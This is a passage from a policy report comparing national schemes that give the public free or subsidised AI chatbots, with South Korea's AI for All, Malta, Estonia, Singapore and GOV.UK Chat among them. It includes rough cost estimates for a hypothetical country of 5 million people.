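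Kazakhstan has a national ChatGPT Edu scheme for teachers. About 44,000 of them sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, an average of 34 each, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*. Prompt counts measure use better than subscription counts do, but these figures come from the company selling the product.

The United Arab Emirates does not belong on this list. A May 2025 story that everyone in the country would get ChatGPT Plus for free was false, and residents still had to pay the usual $20 a month, according to Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE*. heise online's *ChatGPT Plus for everyone* reports that OpenAI had spoken of nationwide access to ChatGPT but had not promised everyone a premium account. The government does not appear to have announced such an offer since.

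| Scheme | Who can use it | What it provides | Model | Cost to the state | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Users of the UK government app | Answers from official guidance | Anthropic's Claude | Not published | 7,800 people in seven weeks, before publicity |
| VICA, Singapore | Anyone with a question for a participating agency | Answers from agencies' own information | Supplier not named | Not published | Over 800,000 queries a month |
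| Malta | Residents with an electronic identity, after a course | One year of a paid chatbot | OpenAI or Microsoft | Secret | 32,000 people finished the course |
| Singapore subscriptions | Citizens aged 18 and over, after a course | Six months of a paid tool | Several companies | Not published | None published |
| AI Leap, Estonia | Pupils and teachers | A learning app | OpenAI | €6 million in 2026, from a secondary source | About half of 20,000 pupils in May |
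| AI for All, South Korea | All residents, from 15 December | General-purpose chatbot and public-service agent | Mainly Korean | 250 billion won proposed for 2027 | None before the launch |

### Whether South Korea is the first

The claim that South Korea is the first G20 country to give all its citizens free AI comes from the headline of Stan's July article. It is probably right if "free AI" means a state-backed, general-purpose chatbot. Malta, Estonia, Singapore, Malaysia and Kazakhstan are not G20 members in their own right. The United Kingdom and France are members, but the UK's GOV.UK Chat answers only questions about government. France has announced plans for a public health chatbot and a conversational assistant, TechRadar reports.

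Nobody appears to have published a check of every G20 member, however, and South Korea's services are not open yet.

Malta has a similar scheme, so the broader claim that no other government has tried anything close is wrong. Malta opened its scheme to the whole country in May, seven months before South Korea's launch date, and residents can get a paid version of ChatGPT, which is probably better than the Korean models. The Maltese scheme is smaller, lasts only a year per person and requires people to take a course first. But a pensioner who wants help with a letter would get much the same service in either country.

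South Korea's programme is unusual mainly because it combines unlimited free use, domestic models, telephone access and agents that the government wants to connect to its own systems. No other scheme covered here combines all four. Other governments do not have to copy all of them, and some depend on things few countries have.

### Universal free access

Providing free access depends more on money than on special technology. South Korea can pay for the chips from its large AI budget. A country without such a budget could still give everyone a free chatbot if it set a daily limit or used a smaller model. It could not promise unlimited use, but most people who ask only occasional questions would hardly notice.

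A government could also follow Malta and require people to finish a course before they can use the chatbot, which controls the cost because many never finish. The course should also make people better at spotting wrong answers. But someone who finds computers difficult may give up partway through. Malta has tried to help by training older people to work through the course with their neighbours in parish halls, which needs volunteers more than money.

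A country could combine the two approaches, with a basic chatbot for everyone and a better one for people who take the course.

### Quotas for domestic models

A quota for domestic models works only where there are domestic models good enough to use. South Korea's quota also reserves a share for companies other than the operator, so it needs several developers. A country with one promising developer could require public bodies to try that developer's model for simple tasks, but a 50% quota would give the company guaranteed demand and little reason to improve.

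A government that uses foreign models can still avoid depending on a single supplier. Technology minister Baroness Lloyd said in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) that GDS built GOV.UK Chat itself and tested OpenAI's models before moving to Anthropic's. GDS has also written sets of sample questions with ideal answers. If Anthropic doubled its prices, GDS could test another company's model on the same questions and see which answers got worse.

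A government could require its service to work with models from at least two companies, preferably from different countries. This would provide some of the protection South Korea wants from its quotas at a small fraction of the cost, though it would not create an AI industry.

### Delivery by messenger and telephone

Few countries have a domestic messenger with KakaoTalk's reach. In many, the most popular messenger is WhatsApp, which the American company Meta owns. A government could offer its assistant on WhatsApp, but Meta would set the terms and could change them. Where people use several messengers, the government would have to build a version for each or leave some people out.

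Phone access is easier to copy. Nearly every country has a phone network, and a government can own its number. The main requirement is software that understands the local language, including the way older people speak it. This could be a serious obstacle for a language with few speakers. Phone access would fill a gap in the British service. When a reader of GDS's launch post asked what people without a smartphone could do, GDS pointed to the ordinary website and said it would look into offering the assistant on it.

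A country could have the AI answer calls without copying SK Telecom's plan for outgoing ones.

### Agents connected to government systems

Applying for public services through an agent is the part most valuable to users and the hardest to copy quickly. To apply for a childcare allowance, an agent may need records from several offices, each with a working API and a legal basis for sharing the data. Even South Korea, which has one of the world's more developed digital governments, had not settled agents' access to such records in late November.

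A country where clerks still keep these records on paper would gain more from digitising them than from buying an agent. In the meantime, a chatbot could explain the allowance. A country with digital records and a secure login could start with one or two benefits that have simple rules.

The British safeguards would not carry over to such an agent. GOV.UK Chat protects privacy partly by refusing personal details, but an agent cannot fill in an application without them. The UK itself is moving slowly. According to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, it plans "agentic answers" by March 2027. This will mean fuller answers and more guidance, and further functions could be added later.

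### Computing allocated by use

South Korea's plan to move chips towards the busiest service makes sense only if the state supplies chips to several competing operators. South Korea has not yet tried the plan, so other governments have no results to learn from.

Most countries will not need their own chips. A government that buys access to a model through an API usually pays for the tokens people use, so it pays nothing for idle chips and the supplier handles busy periods. But unless the government sets a cap, the bill has no upper limit, and it could spend a year's budget in a few months if a popular television programme recommended the service.

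Another government could still copy the principle by offering the public two or three services and paying each company based on how many tasks it completes correctly. A small country might struggle to attract three serious bidders, though.

### An example: a country of 5 million people

A hypothetical country has 5 million people, no language model of its own and a government app that many residents already use. Its ministers like AI for All and want to know which parts they could copy.

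The cheapest option is an assistant like GOV.UK Chat inside the app. If people used it as much as Singaporeans use VICA, it would receive about 670,000 questions a month. Suppose the model reads 10,000 tokens per question, mostly official guidance, and writes 500, and the supplier charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Each answer would then cost a little under 4 cents, and a year's answers would cost about $300,000, or about $3 million at ten times the use.

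A general-purpose chatbot would cost more because people would use it far more. The Korean ministry is planning for about one resident in five to use its services each day. The same share here would be 1 million people. If each of them asked ten questions a day, and each question used 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the bill would be about $38 million a year at the same prices. A cheaper model would lower the bill.

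The country could instead rent chips and run an open model, which anyone can download. It would need 200 chips, based on the Korean estimate of 5,000 daily users per chip. Renting them at the rate in South Korea's budget proposal would cost 17 billion won a year, or about $12 million at 1,400 won to the dollar. The country would also have to pay engineers to keep the system running.

| Option | Assumed use | Rough annual cost of the AI |
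|---|---|---|
| Government information assistant | 670,000 questions a month | $0.3 million |
| General-purpose chatbot on rented chips | 1 million people a day | $12 million |
| General-purpose chatbot bought by the token | 1 million people a day, ten questions each | $38 million |
| ChatGPT Plus after a course | About 296,000 people, the Maltese rate | $71 million |
| ChatGPT Plus for everyone | 5 million people | $1.2 billion |

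The figures are based on assumed token prices and list-price subscriptions, and they exclude staff, testing and the app itself. For the information assistant, those other costs would probably be much larger than the bill for the model. GOV.UK Chat took two and a half years of development and trials. The differences between the options are still large enough to matter. Subscriptions look like poor value for people who ask a few simple questions a day, because the government pays as much for each of them as for a programmer who uses the service for hours.

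The country should probably start with the information assistant and a phone number that reaches it. It could then add an agent for one benefit, such as a childcare allowance. When a parent logged in to the app and asked about the allowance, the assistant would explain the rules from official guidance. An ordinary program would check the family's records, because it applies fixed rules more reliably than a language model. The app would then show a completed form for the parent to correct and approve. Once this worked, ministers could decide whether a free general-purpose chatbot was worth another $12 million or more a year.

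The country would have to buy secure hosting, speech software for the telephone line, independent security tests and access to two suppliers' models. It should build the search system, the test questions and the links to government records itself, or at least own them, because they would let it change suppliers later. It could leave out the quotas and the plan for allocating chips.

A government that relied on foreign models would give up most of the industrial benefit South Korea hopes for, because its AI spending would go abroad and its people's questions would do little to improve local models. It would also have less influence over how well the models handled its language. Foreign companies would process sensitive questions, although a contract could limit what they kept. The UK's Government Digital Service, for example, uses a private copy of Anthropic's model within its own Amazon account.

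Having two suppliers would protect the country if one company withdrew, but not if both were American and the United States restricted exports. An open model running on chips rented in the country would keep working, though its answers might be worse. If the country could not afford to keep such a model ready, it would need enough staff to process childcare claims without AI while it looked for a replacement.
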